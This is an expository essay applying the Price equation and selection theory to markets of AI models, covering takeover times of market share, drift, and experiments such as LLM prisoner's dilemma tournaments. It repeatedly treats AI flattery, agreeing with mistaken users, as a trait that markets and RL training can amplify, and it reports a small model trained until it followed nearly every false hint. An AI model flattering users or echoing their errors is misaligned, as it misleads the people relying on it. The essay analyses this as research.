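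According to Gardner, any statement about selection has to specify the unit, the arena (the population in which the units compete), the character and the target (the kind of success that counts). "The market is selecting for flattery" specifies only the character, whereas someone with the figures could check a statement that specifies all four, such as "Among chat models sold to consumers, those that agree more often with mistaken users are gaining users faster."

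### Companies, models and configurations

The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of measure. A company may offer several models and run each in several configurations. The Price equation can handle all these levels together, because a company is itself a small population of models. At the level of companies, the transmission term contains the growth factor of each company c multiplied by the change in its average trait. Applying the equation inside the company gives

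w_cΔz_c = Cov(w, z among its models) + E(wΔz among its models)

The same step works for a model and its configurations. Substituting twice gives the nested form:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) between companies
+ the average Cov(w, z) between models within a company
+ the average Cov(w, z) between configurations within a model
+ E(wΔz) over configurations

The averages weight each company or model by its share at the start. If operators copy every configuration exactly, the last line is zero, and up to three levels of selection remain.

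How much of the change is attributed to each level depends on which company owns which models. Suppose one company owns models 1 and 4 from the earlier example and another owns models 2 and 3. The companies then grow at nearly the same rate, so selection between them accounts for about 2% of the rise in the average. If the first company instead owns models 1 and 2 and the second owns 3 and 4, selection between companies accounts for about 64%, even though the models, their users and the total change are the same.

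Okasha and Otsuka warn against inferring causes from such figures. A herd of fast deer will do better than a herd of slow deer even if predators catch deer one at a time and being in a herd makes no difference. The covariance between herds is then a by-product of selection between individuals. Similarly, the company that owns models 3 and 4 grows faster even if customers choose each model on its merits, regardless of its maker.

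A change of default shows how the labels depend on the level of analysis. Companies P and Q each handle half of all tokens. Q has one model, which agrees with mistaken users at a rate of 0.3. P also has one model but runs it with either a plain system prompt, which gives a rate of 0.2, or a warm one, which gives a rate of 0.5. At first the plain prompt is the default and gets 90% of P's traffic. P then makes the warm prompt the default, and it gets 90% instead. Each company still handles half of all tokens, but P's average rate rises from 0.23 to 0.47 and the market average rises from 0.265 to 0.385.

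| Level at which one counts types | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 0 | 0.12 |
| Model | 0 | 0.12 |
| Configuration | 0.12 | 0 |

When we count by company, neither company grew relative to the other, and one changed its behaviour. The same is true when we count by model, even though P's weights did not change. When we count by configuration, the warm prompt grew ninefold and the plain one shrank to a ninth, but neither prompt itself changed. Exact copying therefore removes the transmission term only at the level where the copying is exact. The absence of transmission at the configuration level also depends on the warm prompt having already existed. If P had written it for the occasion, it would have been a mutation, and its effect would have appeared as transmission at all three levels.

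The Price equation can also describe selection among a single model's answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely. The population is all possible pairs of a prompt and an answer. A pair's share of the population is its probability, and its growth factor is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. An answer's traits, such as flattery, are the same whichever version of the model produces it, so the transmission term is zero.

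They tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a hint from the user that was sometimes wrong, and the training rewarded only correct answers. They measured flattery by how much changing the hint changed the answer on 512 fixed questions with false hints. After each of 100 training steps, they calculated the covariance. The running total closely matched the change in flattery they measured directly from separate samples, including in runs where the model came to follow nearly every false hint.

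Retraining is thus transmission if one counts models, because the descendant differs from its ancestor, and selection if one counts possible answers. Dalla Riva classes training as development and so keeps weight adjustment out of the equation. The algebra permits both treatments, so anyone who claims that an AI population changed "by selection" has to name the level.

### The dispute over what the equation explains

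The equation holds for any figures, which its critics regard as a weakness. In 2012, the economist Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. The advice is always true but doesn't help anyone score. In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), van Veelen argued that the equation achieves its generality by making its terms meaningless, except under restrictive assumptions about how fitness depends on traits.

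The details of the objection concern a common way of rewriting the covariance:

Cov(w, z) = slope × Var(z)

The slope comes from the straight line that best fits a plot of growth factor against trait. Many authors read it as the effect of the trait on growth. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, tested that reading on artificial data. In one data set, fitness rose with the square of a genetic score, with no separate linear effect. The straight-line version of the equation still balanced exactly, but its slope was 0.984 rather than zero. Van Veelen proposes a family of Price-like equations, one for each possible shape of the relationship, and uses ordinary statistics to decide which shape fits the data. If the slope changes when the make-up of the population changes, the chosen shape may be wrong.

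The four models' growth factors happen to equal 0.9 plus the rate of agreeing, so the slope is 1 whatever the shares are. If the growth factor were instead 1 plus the square of the rate, the slope would be 0.67 with the original shares and 0.78 with the shares reversed (40% for model 4 and 10% for model 1). The rule connecting flattery to growth would be the same in both cases, but someone who mistook the slope for that rule would conclude that users had become fonder of flattery.

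Price had similar doubts. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not separate selection pressure from the properties of the population. A covariance of 0.0216 can come from a slope of 1 and a variance of 0.0216, or from a slope of 2 and a variance of 0.0108. In the second case, customers respond twice as strongly to a difference between models, but the models differ less.

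Defenders of the equation accept that it is an identity. Frank had himself called it a mathematical tautology in the 1990s, meaning that it expresses one quantity in two equivalent ways, as much useful mathematics does. He replied that the critics expected a general definition to do what a detailed model does. He argued that any other formula for the total change would also need further assumptions to make predictions, and would predict just as well with them. Gardner answered the football joke by saying that a child who has never seen the game does need to hear that the aim is to score more goals. Gardner regards the equation as a definition of selection, not a forecast. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which applies the equation to changes in songs, also concedes that the equation's right-hand side only rearranges known facts, but holds that this criticism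 misses the point.

The two sides agree on the mathematics, and their disagreement matters less than it might seem when copying is exact. An identity and one example are enough to refute the claim that a population of exact copies cannot change its average traits, because that claim is about what is possible. Van Veelen's objection applies fully to whether flattery is actually making some AI models grow faster, because rearranging the market's figures cannot answer a question about causes.

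### From description to cause and forecast

Okasha and Otsuka contrast sorting the money in a purse into coins and notes, which only describes it, with asking where each part came from, which requires outside knowledge. The covariance of 0.0216 could likewise have arisen in several ways. Users may prefer models that agree with them. Model 4 may be cheap as well as flattering, and users may care only about the price. Or Model 4 may have grown by luck, in which case the covariance reflects random drift. Gardner removes luck by replacing the growth that occurred with the growth expected on average over all the ways things might have gone, but that expectation has to come from a model of the market.

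An experiment can separate some of these causes. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of twenty agents solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In one market, wrong answers cost money, and the researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose prompts were rewritten versions of successful agents' prompts. Accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In a control, they removed two agents at random each round and also chose the replacements' parents at random, so success had no influence. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs this could have been chance.

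The control estimates the effect of rewriting alone, which belongs in the transmission term. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market than in the control, so Pilgrim and colleagues could credit selection with that difference. They could not do the same for answer length, which grew from 312 to 443 tokens in the market and to 383 in the control, because the final lengths were too close to distinguish. Someone who had seen only the market would probably have credited selection with the whole increase. If the replacements had been exact copies, rewriting could not have contributed, and only random drift would have changed the control.

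One thing a forecast needs beyond the equation's own terms is the full list of types with their shares and traits, because the equation yields only a new average. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) points out that nobody can apply the equation to the next generation without knowing the whole distribution. For example, the market of four models can be compared with a market of two that have equal shares and rates of about 0.073 and 0.367. The growth factor is again 0.9 plus the rate. Both markets start with an average rate of 0.220 and a covariance of 0.0216, and both reach an average of 0.239 after one period. In the second period, the average rises by 0.0225 in the market of four and by 0.0186 in the market of two.

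The forecaster also needs a rule that gives the growth factors for the coming period, and some reason to think the rule will continue to hold. Van Veelen's work helps in choosing the form of such a rule, but *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on it, notes that his method does not predict the outcome of selection either. The third requirement is a rule for how traits change. When copying is exact, the rule is that traits stay the same. This rule does not cover models that enter from outside, which need a separate term.

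Predicting the effect of an intervention requires a causal rule. Suppose a regulator makes the developer of model 4 reduce the model's rate of agreeing from 0.6 to 0.3 before the first period begins. If flattery attracts the model's users, its growth factor falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and it ends the period with 11.0% of the market. If its low price attracts them, its growth factor stays at 1.5 and it ends with 13.4%. The original figures for the four models fit both explanations equally well.

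## How fast and how far selection goes when nothing new arises

Forecasting a market of AI models requires growth factors for every future period, and the simplest assumption is that they stay constant. Exact copying already keeps every trait unchanged, so under this assumption repeated multiplication gives the future of a closed market. Real growth factors rarely stay constant for long, so the figures below are benchmarks. They show how quickly selection among unchanging models can work and where it has to stop.

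### Four models over twenty periods

At the start, model 4 in the four-model market had 10% of use. It agreed with mistaken users more often than the others, in 60% of cases, and its use also grew fastest, by 50% a period. If all four growth factors stay constant, the market develops like this:

| Period | Model 4's share | Average rate of agreeing | Variance of growth factors | Rise in the average over the next period |
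|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.220 | 0.0216 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 35% | 0.346 | 0.0395 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.492 | 0.0294 | 0.021 |
| 15 | 90% | 0.566 | 0.0108 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 97% | 0.590 | 0.0032 | 0.002 |

Total use grows more than 340-fold along the way, which no market could sustain for long. The shares don't depend on this growth, because only the ratios between growth factors affect them. If every growth factor were two thirds as large, use of model 4 would stay level while use of the others shrank, and the shares and averages in the table would be the same.

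The average cannot exceed 0.60 because it is a weighted average of four fixed rates, the highest of which is 0.60. To raise it above 0.60, someone would have to build or configure a model that agrees more often.

The average eventually approaches the trait value of the fastest-growing model, which need not be the most extreme value. If models 3 and 4 swapped rates, model 3 would agree in 60% of cases and model 4 in 30%. The average would climb from 0.25 to about 0.33 by period 9, then fall back towards 0.30 as model 4 displaced model 3. Constant growth factors and unchanging models are enough to produce this reversal, though an observer might attribute it to a change in users' tastes or to a developer's repair.

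Selection also reduces the variation that drives it. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, proves that Fisher's link between variance and rising average growth also holds in continuous time if each type's growth rate is constant. Once one type makes up nearly the whole population, little variance remains and the average hardly changes. Variance can rise at first, because the fastest type adds to it by spreading while still rare. In the four-model market, variance peaks at about 0.040 after six periods. By period 20, the average is rising at about a ninth of its original pace, though model 4's advantage over each rival is unchanged. The next section covers laboratory populations of unchanging lines, which allow direct tests of both limits.

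### How many bits selection can supply

A model that starts with a quarter of the market can double its share only twice before it reaches 100%, and one that starts with a millionth can double it only about twenty times. Each doubling counts as one bit of selection, a measure that Yudkowsky also uses in the post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. Raising a model's share from q to nearly the whole market is therefore at most log₂(1/q) bits of selection.

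Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, generalize this limit. They compare the current mix of types with the mix that selection is leading to, and treat the difference as the information that the population has "left to learn". When a single type is going to win, this quantity is log₂(1/q), where q is that type's current share. In Model 4's market, it falls from 3.3 bits at the start to 0.04 bits after twenty periods.

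The measure comes from population genetics. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), Motoo Kimura defined the information in a genetic outcome as the negative logarithm of its probability of arising by chance. He found that information builds up in proportion to the fitness that a population gives up while a better gene replaces a worse one. Kimura and Crow (1969), in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, concluded that an older formula by J. B. S. Haldane was still a useful estimate of the fitness given up. For organisms with one copy of each gene, the formula is −ln q₀, where q₀ is the better gene's starting share. This is log₂(1/q₀) in different units, and it does not depend on the strength of selection. For AI models, the winner's share is multiplied in each period by its own growth factor divided by the market's average.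 The logarithms of those ratios add up to ln(1/q₀), however many periods the takeover lasts.

Selection can go faster among AI models than among living things. Yudkowsky points out in his post that two parents with sixteen children can undergo at most three bits of selection in a generation, since two of the sixteen must survive to keep the population level. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, quotes the physicist David MacKay's summary of Kimura's result, which is that selection supplies at most one bit per generation if a generation is the time in which the population doubles. No such limit applies to an operator, who can move all traffic from one model to another in an afternoon. Selection could then supply all log₂(1/q) available bits in a single step, but no more than that.

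The winning model's weights come from training, so selection should not be credited with them. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, criticise a similar error in biology, where a common method counts two bits for every DNA letter at which a change would do harm. They apply the method to a theoretical model in which each letter's effect depends on all the others. In that model, a genome of five million letters stops evolving after about 17 helpful mutations, because any further single change would make it worse. The method would then give a figure of ten million bits, although selection never altered the vast majority of the letters. Likewise, small changes to a finished AI model's weights may spoil it, even though selection in the market shaped none of those weights.

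The number of bits doesn't measure how much the outcome matters. In the four-model market, selection amounting to slightly more than three bits raises the average rate from 0.22 to about 0.60.

### How long a takeover takes

Takeover times are simplest to calculate with odds, meaning a type's share divided by everyone else's. With two models, each period multiplies the first model's odds by the ratio of the growth factors, w₁/w₂. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into addition:

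ln(odds after t periods) = ln(odds at the start) + t × ln(w₁/w₂)

Biologists use the formula in reverse to measure selection. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* tracked two strains of a bacterium that lives inside insect cells, plotted the logarithm of their ratio against time, and used the slope to measure the advantage of one strain over the other. The same method would work for any two AI models with published usage figures.

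The table applies the formula to a model that competes with one rival. A 10% advantage means that w₁/w₂ is 1.1 each quarter.

| Advantage per quarter | Quarters from 1% to 50% | Quarters from 1% to 99% | Quarters from one in a million to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 232 | 464 | 698 |
| 10% | 48 | 96 | 145 |
| 50% | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The size of a model's advantage affects how quickly it spreads more than its starting share does. With an advantage of 10% a quarter, a model takes twelve years to grow from 1% of the market to 50%, far longer than developers usually keep a model in service. With an advantage of 50% a quarter, it takes less than three years. A model that starts ten thousand times rarer than 1% needs only about three times as long to reach half the market.

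Shares change slowly for most of that time. The standard equation for the speed of such a change is s × q × (1 − q), where q is the model's share and s is its advantage. Kimura and Crow found that it holds under a wide range of conditions. With a 10% quarterly advantage, a model with a 1% share gains less than a tenth of a percentage point in its first quarter and has only about 3% after three years. At a 50% share, the same advantage adds more than two points a quarter. Someone who waits for a large shift in shares before acting will therefore notice the change late, even though the log odds rise at the same rate from the first quarter to the last.

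The advantage has to be a ratio of growth factors. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, found that many laboratory studies instead divide one growth rate by another, which gives misleading results. Suppose one model's use grows by 2% a quarter and its rival's by 1%, while in another market the figures are 100% and 50%. In both markets the first model grows "twice as fast" as its rival, but it takes about 466 quarters to go from a 1% share to 50% in the first market and about 16 in the second.

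### A rare type after a change in the environment

The formula assumes a steady advantage. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao work out what happens when the advantage varies randomly from one generation to the next. In their model, the environment is in one of two states each generation, and every individual takes one of two actions. One action succeeds in the first state and the other in the second. Individuals whose action succeeds leave m offspring, and the rest leave none. All members of a lineage take the first action with the same probability f.

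If the first state comes up with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. With p at 0.8, any single individual has the best chance with the first action, but a lineage that always chose it would die out the first time the other state occurred. A lineage that splits its members 80 to 20 always leaves survivors. Lo and Zhao call the loss from any other behaviour growth regret:

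regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

The environment then changes permanently from p_old to p_new. A fraction q₀ of the population already behaves in the way that is best in the new environment, and the rest keep the old behaviour. Neither lineage mutates or learns, so only their shares of the population can change. The adapted lineage's log odds rise by an average of Δ per generation, where Δ equals the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment.

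Suppose p_old = 0.5 and p_new = 0.8. In the more common state, which occurs in four generations out of five, the adapted lineage's odds are multiplied by 1.6. In the other state, they are multiplied by 0.4. The average change in log odds, Δ, is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. The adapted lineage wins in the long run, but the drops in its odds could easily make it look like the worse one in a short record.

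Lo and Zhao prove that the population's regret eventually shrinks at a rate of 2Δ from any starting share q₀ above zero. The factor of two arises because regret near the optimum depends on the square of the error, so halving the maladapted share cuts regret to a quarter. In the example, regret falls by about a third each generation once this phase begins. A rare lineage must first become common, which takes about ln(1/q₀)/Δ generations, or roughly 24 from a 1% share and 72 from a share of one in a million. If q₀ is zero, the population never adapts because it contains no copies of the lineage for selection to spread.

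Inherited learning removes that dependence. In the Lamarckian version, the maladapted lineage closes a fraction λ of the gap to the best behaviour every generation and passes the improvement on. Adaptation then takes a bounded time even if nobody starts with the right behaviour. Lo and Zhao simulated both versions 200,000 times for a change from 0.4 to 0.6, with one individual in ten thousand adapted at the start and λ = 0.1:

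| Regret remaining | Generations by selection alone | Generations with inherited learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 |

Nearly all of the difference is the time spent waiting for the adapted lineage to become common. The wait formula gives about 114 generations when the lineage starts this rare. Once it is common, selection needs 15 generations to cut regret from 1% to 0.1%, and learning needs 11. Slow learning can even take longer than selection alone. With λ = 0.01, it takes 223 generations to reach 1% regret, compared with 145 for selection alone.

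In the Price equation, the learning belongs in the transmission term. If agents also generate and test one variant of themselves per generation, the number of generations falls from 22 to about six.

Learning quickly doesn't help a lineage that is learning the wrong behaviour. Lo and Zhao show that a lineage which learns towards a mistaken target settles there, and that only selection for an unchanging, better-suited lineage then corrects the population. This can be very slow. If the best behaviour is 0.8 and the learners settle at 0.75, the better lineage's advantage is only 0.007 per generation, and the wait is about 650 generations if it starts at 1% of the population. "Better" here means faster-growing, which in a market may or may not be what people want.

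The model is deliberately simple. Every individual that picks the wrong action leaves no offspring, whereas an AI model that fails at a task usually keeps most of its customers. Each lineage's success also depends only on its behaviour and the environment, not on how common it is.

### What keeps several models in use

If growth factors stay constant, the fastest-growing model eventually takes over the whole population. Many real populations instead settle into a lasting mixture, so some advantage must disappear or reverse before the takeover is complete.

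Types may not compete for the same customers. If programmers and people who want a companion choose models separately, selection runs separately in each group, and each has its own winner. Suppose programming accounts for 60% of use and companionship for the rest. If the programming winner agrees with mistaken users at a rate of 0.1 and the companionship winner at a rate of 0.6, the market average settles at 0.30. If companionship later grew to 60% of use, the average would rise to 0.40 without either winner losing a customer to the other. Data would be needed to determine how far the actual AI market divides in this way.

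An advantage can also shrink as a type spreads. Suppose model A gains 20% a quarter on model B when A is rare, but its servers slow down as it becomes popular, and the advantage reaches zero at a share of 80%. A gains share below that point and loses it above, so the market settles near 80 to 20. If A's rate of agreeing is 0.6 and B's is 0.1, the average stops at 0.50, short of the ceiling of 0.6. Baez and Pollard discuss the general case as an "evolutionarily stable state", the biologist John Maynard Smith's term for a mix that selection restores after any small enough disturbance.

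The bacteria *Escherichia coli* and *Salmonella* Typhimurium, for example, coexist in the same nutrient broth. *The strength of interspecies interaction in a microbial community determines its susceptibility* therefore measured each one's advantage within the first 15 generations or so, before the mixture reached a steady state. Extrapolating from that early advantage with the takeover formula would have wrongly predicted the loss of one species.

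Popularity may also help a model, for example if programmers write tools for whichever one is most common. A model might then lose market share when it has 5% of the market but gain share when it has 60%, so the starting shares would decide the winner. This makes variety harder to maintain, and a better model may never reach the share at which it would start to gain.

Market shares can also stop changing when the market is full. Chevin describes two types that grow at different speeds but can reach the same maximum population. The faster one pulls ahead while there is room to grow, but its advantage shrinks to zero as the population nears the maximum. A model that is better at signing up new customers would likewise stop gaining share once everyone had signed up, unless it could also win customers from its rivals.

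Changing demand can interrupt a takeover, but it doesn't reliably preserve variety. If model A has a 10% advantage over model B one year and B has the same advantage the next, the ratio of their use returns to where it started and neither wins. The outcome over time depends on the product of each model's growth factors, not their average. A model whose use repeatedly grows by 60% in one quarter and halves in the next has an average growth factor of 1.05, but it loses 20% of its use every two quarters, so it will eventually disappear against a rival whose use stays level.

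An AI model can return after it disappears from use. In the equations that Baez and Pollard study, a type whose population is zero stays at zero, so selection among running models can't bring back one that nobody runs. But a company that stops running a model can keep the file, and someone can use it to start an exact copy years later.

### Chance when the types or the choosers are few

Some models grow because a large customer happened to pick them. If luck alone decides growth and nothing new enters, random drift still ends with one type making up the whole population, and each type's chance of being that one equals its starting share. In the four-model market, the average rate of agreeing would finish at 0.1 with a probability of 40%, at 0.2 with 30%, at 0.3 with 20% and at 0.6 with 10%. The expected final rate is 0.22, the same as the starting average, although any single market would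 end at one of those four rates.

When drift acts alongside selection, a favourable type can die out while it is still rare. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) study a favourable gene variant that starts as one copy among 100, with no further mutation. Even with a 3% advantage, standard theory gives the variant only about a 6% chance of taking over, compared with 1% by luck alone. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of the possible outcomes. If takeover were certain, selection would supply the full 6.6 bits, but a 6% chance corresponds to less than a tenth of a bit. Information stops accumulating once the variant has spread through the whole population or died out.

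Drift is strongest in small populations. As a rough rule, it outweighs selection when the advantage is smaller than one divided by the number of individuals. For AI, the relevant number is how many independent decisions are made about which model to use, which may be far smaller than the number of running instances. A company that picks one model for 50,000 employees makes one decision. In a market of twenty equally large customers, an advantage of less than about 5% would be hard to distinguish from luck. If millions of people chose for themselves, even a very small advantage would be noticeable.

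The simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues show the effects of both selection and chance. Each population began with twenty founding agents, and the researchers traced the agents present after 25 rounds back to those founders. In the control, where they removed two agents at random each round, an average of 6.7 founding lineages remained and the largest held 32% of the population. In a market that charged agents for each token they wrote, an average of 1.3 lineages remained and the largest held 93%. Turnover was almost the same, since about two agents per round went bankrupt in the market. However, the market removed unprofitable agents, and every new agent descended from one of the five most profitable survivors, while in the control chance decided both which agents left and which were copied. Prompts changed at each replacement, so the copies were not exact and their traits had no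 fixed upper limit. The control still lost two thirds of its founding lineages, although none had an advantage.

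## Experiments with lines that do not change

If types never change, selection among them should be able to move a population's average a long way, but no further than the most extreme type available. Selection within a single type should have no effect. A botanist tested both predictions on beans more than a century ago, and researchers have since run populations of AI models under rules that create nearly the same conditions.

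### Beans and sticklebacks

In 1903 the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen published his first results from experiments with a garden bean called Princess. Bean plants fertilise themselves, so all the descendants of one plant are almost identical genetically. Johannsen called such a group a pure line. A commercial bag of beans contains many pure lines. When Johannsen sowed the heaviest seeds from a mixed lot, the seeds of the next crop were heavier on average than when he sowed the lightest.

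He then raised 19 pure lines separately. Their average seed weights ranged from about 0.35 to about 0.64 grams, and the differences between lines persisted from one generation to the next. Seeds within a line also varied in weight, but after six generations of selection by weight, the offspring of heavy seeds were no heavier than the offspring of light seeds from the same line.

A bean's weight depends partly on its place in the pod and on how well the plant grew, and its offspring inherit neither. Differences between instances of one AI model are also temporary, so an operator who kept only the instances that answered best one day would not get better answers the next.

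Selection between Johannsen's lines could have raised the average to at most about 0.64 grams. Reaching that would have taken about 4.2 bits of selection if the 19 lines had been equally common at the start.

Wild populations also adapt by using differences they already have. Threespine sticklebacks in the sea usually have a full row of bony plates along each side, while those in lakes often have only a few. Most of the difference comes from a single gene, *Eda*. The variant for few plates is rare in the sea but becomes common after marine fish colonise fresh water. In Loberg Lake in Alaska, which marine sticklebacks colonised in the 1980s, nearly all the fish had full plates in 1990 and only about one in ten did by 2001. This change did not require a new mutation, but sticklebacks are a looser test than beans because mating reshuffles their genes every generation, so a fish is never an exact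 copy of its parent.

### Language models in a prisoner's dilemma

In a similar experiment, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, put commercial AI models from OpenAI and Google into a population with ten simple programs, let them all play a game against one another, and made more copies of whichever types scored well.

The game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player therefore always scores more by defecting. Cooperating may earn more points over a repeated match, because the opponent can punish a defection later. Each match had a fixed chance of ending after every round (10%, 25% or 75%, depending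 on the tournament), and the language models' prompt included this figure.

Most of the tournaments began with 24 agents, two of each type. Every agent played every other, which made 276 matches per phase, and each tournament had five phases. Between phases, the researchers divided each type's average score per move by the average for all types, squared the result to strengthen selection, and multiplied the type's number of copies by it. They then rounded to whole agents and adjusted the total back to 24.

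Within a tournament, every copy of a language model had the same weights, instructions and settings, and no memory of earlier matches. Six of the seven tournaments also had no mutation, so only the number of copies of each type could change. The older pair of models was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer pair was GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

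| Language models | Chance of ending each round | Types that gained copies | Types that died out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 10% | Win-Stay Lose-Shift (2 to 6), Grim Trigger (2 to 5), Bayesian (2 to 3) | Four simple programs |
| Older pair | 25% | Tit for Tat (2 to 3) | None |
| Newer pair | 10% | Bayesian (2 to 7), OpenAI (2 to 3) | Two simple programs |
| Newer pair | 25% | None | None |
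| Newer pair | 75% | Gemini (2 to 16), Suspicious Tit for Tat (2 to 8) | OpenAI and nine simple programs |
| Newer pair and Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | Gemini and Bayesian (4 to 6 each), Claude (4 to 5) | Random |

Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The suspicious version does the same but defects first. Grim Trigger cooperates until its opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. Win-Stay Lose-Shift repeats a move that scored well and switches after one that didn't. The Bayesian program estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply.

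The 75% tournament produced by far the largest change. Most matches ended after one round. Gemini cooperated in only 2.2% of its moves, while OpenAI's model cooperated in 95.7%. The number of Gemini agents went from 2 to 4, 8, 17 and finally 16, and OpenAI's model had no agents left by the third phase. For the language models alone, those rates imply that average cooperation fell from 49% to about 2%, even though neither model was retrained or given different instructions.

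By the fourth phase, only Gemini and Suspicious Tit for Tat remained, and both nearly always defected against each other and against their own copies. Almost every move earned one point, so neither type had much of an advantage for selection to act on, and only one agent changed type before the last phase.

The average score was also lower at the end than at the start, although selection had rewarded high scores in every phase. The defectors had eliminated the cooperators they earned more from and were left to play each other, and mutual defection gives a pair the lowest total in the game. Exact copying therefore doesn't guarantee that selection improves what it rewards, because each type's score depends on which other types are present.

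This also explains why Gemini and OpenAI's model had almost the same tournament averages, at 2.21 and 2.17 points per move. OpenAI's figure covers only the first two phases, when there were still other cooperators to play, while Gemini's includes the late phases of mutual defection. A type's growth depended on how its score compared with the other types' average in the same phase, which an average over the whole tournament doesn't show.

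### A difference that appears only in some conditions

A test that used only lower chances of a match ending each round could have missed the difference between the two newer models. At a 10% chance, Gemini cooperated in 85% of its moves and OpenAI's model in 88%. At 25%, the figures were 77% and 87%. The two models diverged almost completely only at 75%.

The weights were the same in all three tournaments, so each copy kept a way of responding to the stated odds rather than a fixed rate of cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros also collected the models' written reasons for their moves and analysed a sample. In the 75% tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 sampled explanations mentioned how long the match might last, compared with 3 of 10 from OpenAI's model. Models that behave alike in one setting may differ a lot in another, so an auditor who wants to predict what selection will do to a set of AI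 models should test them in the conditions where they will compete.

The tournament with three language models shows that defectors don't always win. After an opponent exploited it, Claude went back to cooperating 63% of the time, OpenAI's model 47% and Gemini 9%. Claude, the most forgiving, gained an agent, while OpenAI's model lost one and Gemini gained two. Growth did not simply rise or fall with forgiveness, though a difference of one or two agents in a single tournament could easily be luck.

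The main weakness of these results is that the researchers ran each core condition only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Gemini's eightfold growth at 75% is large and obviously explained by the game's scoring, but the smaller changes at 10% are much less certain.

The rounding rule also hid small advantages. A type with two copies gained a third only if its score was at least about 12% above the average, and lost one only if it was at least about 13% below. A type that scored 10% above average in every phase would have stayed at two copies, although without rounding its numbers would have more than doubled over the four rounds of reproduction. The newer models' tournament at 25%, in which no type's numbers changed, therefore doesn't show that all twelve types were equally fit. According to the discussion, OpenAI's model declined in the older models' tournament at 25%, but the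 table of populations shows it steady at two copies throughout.

The seventh tournament added what the researchers call mutation by putting an agent that plays at random back into the population each phase. Random play was one of the original types, so this was more like returning an old model to service than inventing a new one. The reintroduction kept one copy of a losing type in the population. The Bayesian program finished with four copies, compared with seven in the comparable tournament without reintroduction, but each tournament was run only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

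### Selecting the recipe for a model

Dalla Riva selected training recipes rather than copying whole models, as the researchers had in the tournaments. The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, and were small enough that whole populations could be studied in a laboratory. Each recipe had a value between 0 and 1 that set how much of a certain kind of material the model saw in training. Recipes whose models did better on a test were more likely to become parents of the next generation.

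Both experiments used code in the programming language Lisp, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. In the first, the recipe value controlled how much of the training material carried a label stating whether the brackets balanced. The test was to predict that label. The error fell from 25.6 with no labelled material to 0.19 with the maximum, and selection raised the average recipe value from 0.46 to 0.92. This was a fairly easy success because the training material contained the answers to the test.

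The second experiment removed the labels. The recipe value was the proportion of training code that still had its brackets, and the test measured whether a model predicted valid code better than code with shuffled brackets. A model trained without brackets scored −0.002, so it predicted both about equally well. At a recipe value of 0.1 the score was 0.46, and at 1 it was 0.78. Over 25 generations, selection raised the average recipe value from 0.47 to 0.89.

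It isn't clear whether new variation contributed to these increases. The paper's mathematical theory includes mutation, but the description of the two experiments doesn't include whether the recipes mutated. The starting averages are about what an even spread of first recipes from 0 to 1 would give. In that case, some would already have been close to 1, and selection could have reached 0.92 or 0.89 without any new recipes. If all the first recipes had been close to the average, mutation would have been necessary.

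Dalla Riva compares the average recipe value in the population with the average among the parents chosen from it, before they have offspring. This isolates selection in either case, because the difference is exactly the selection term of the Price equation, with test performance as fitness.

Mutation can't affect the difference between the parents' average recipe value and the population's, because no offspring exist yet. In the second experiment, the parents' average was at least as high as the population's in nearly every generation, so selection was pushing the value up almost throughout, even if mutation was also changing it.

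Selection probably weakened as the experiment went on. Raising the recipe value from 0 to 0.1 gave more than half of the improvement in the test score available over the full range from 0 to 1. Once most recipes were well above 0.1, they differed less in performance, so selection had less to act on. This may partly explain why the average rose unevenly, along with luck in the choice of parents.

Dalla Riva measured that luck in another experiment. When parents are drawn at random, with better performers more likely to be drawn, the change in each generation has a predictable average and spread. He tracked the models' average prediction error and compared its change at the selection stage with both predictions. About 96% of the changes fell within the range that should contain 95% of them. The cumulative effect of selection was weak, but it persistently reduced the error.

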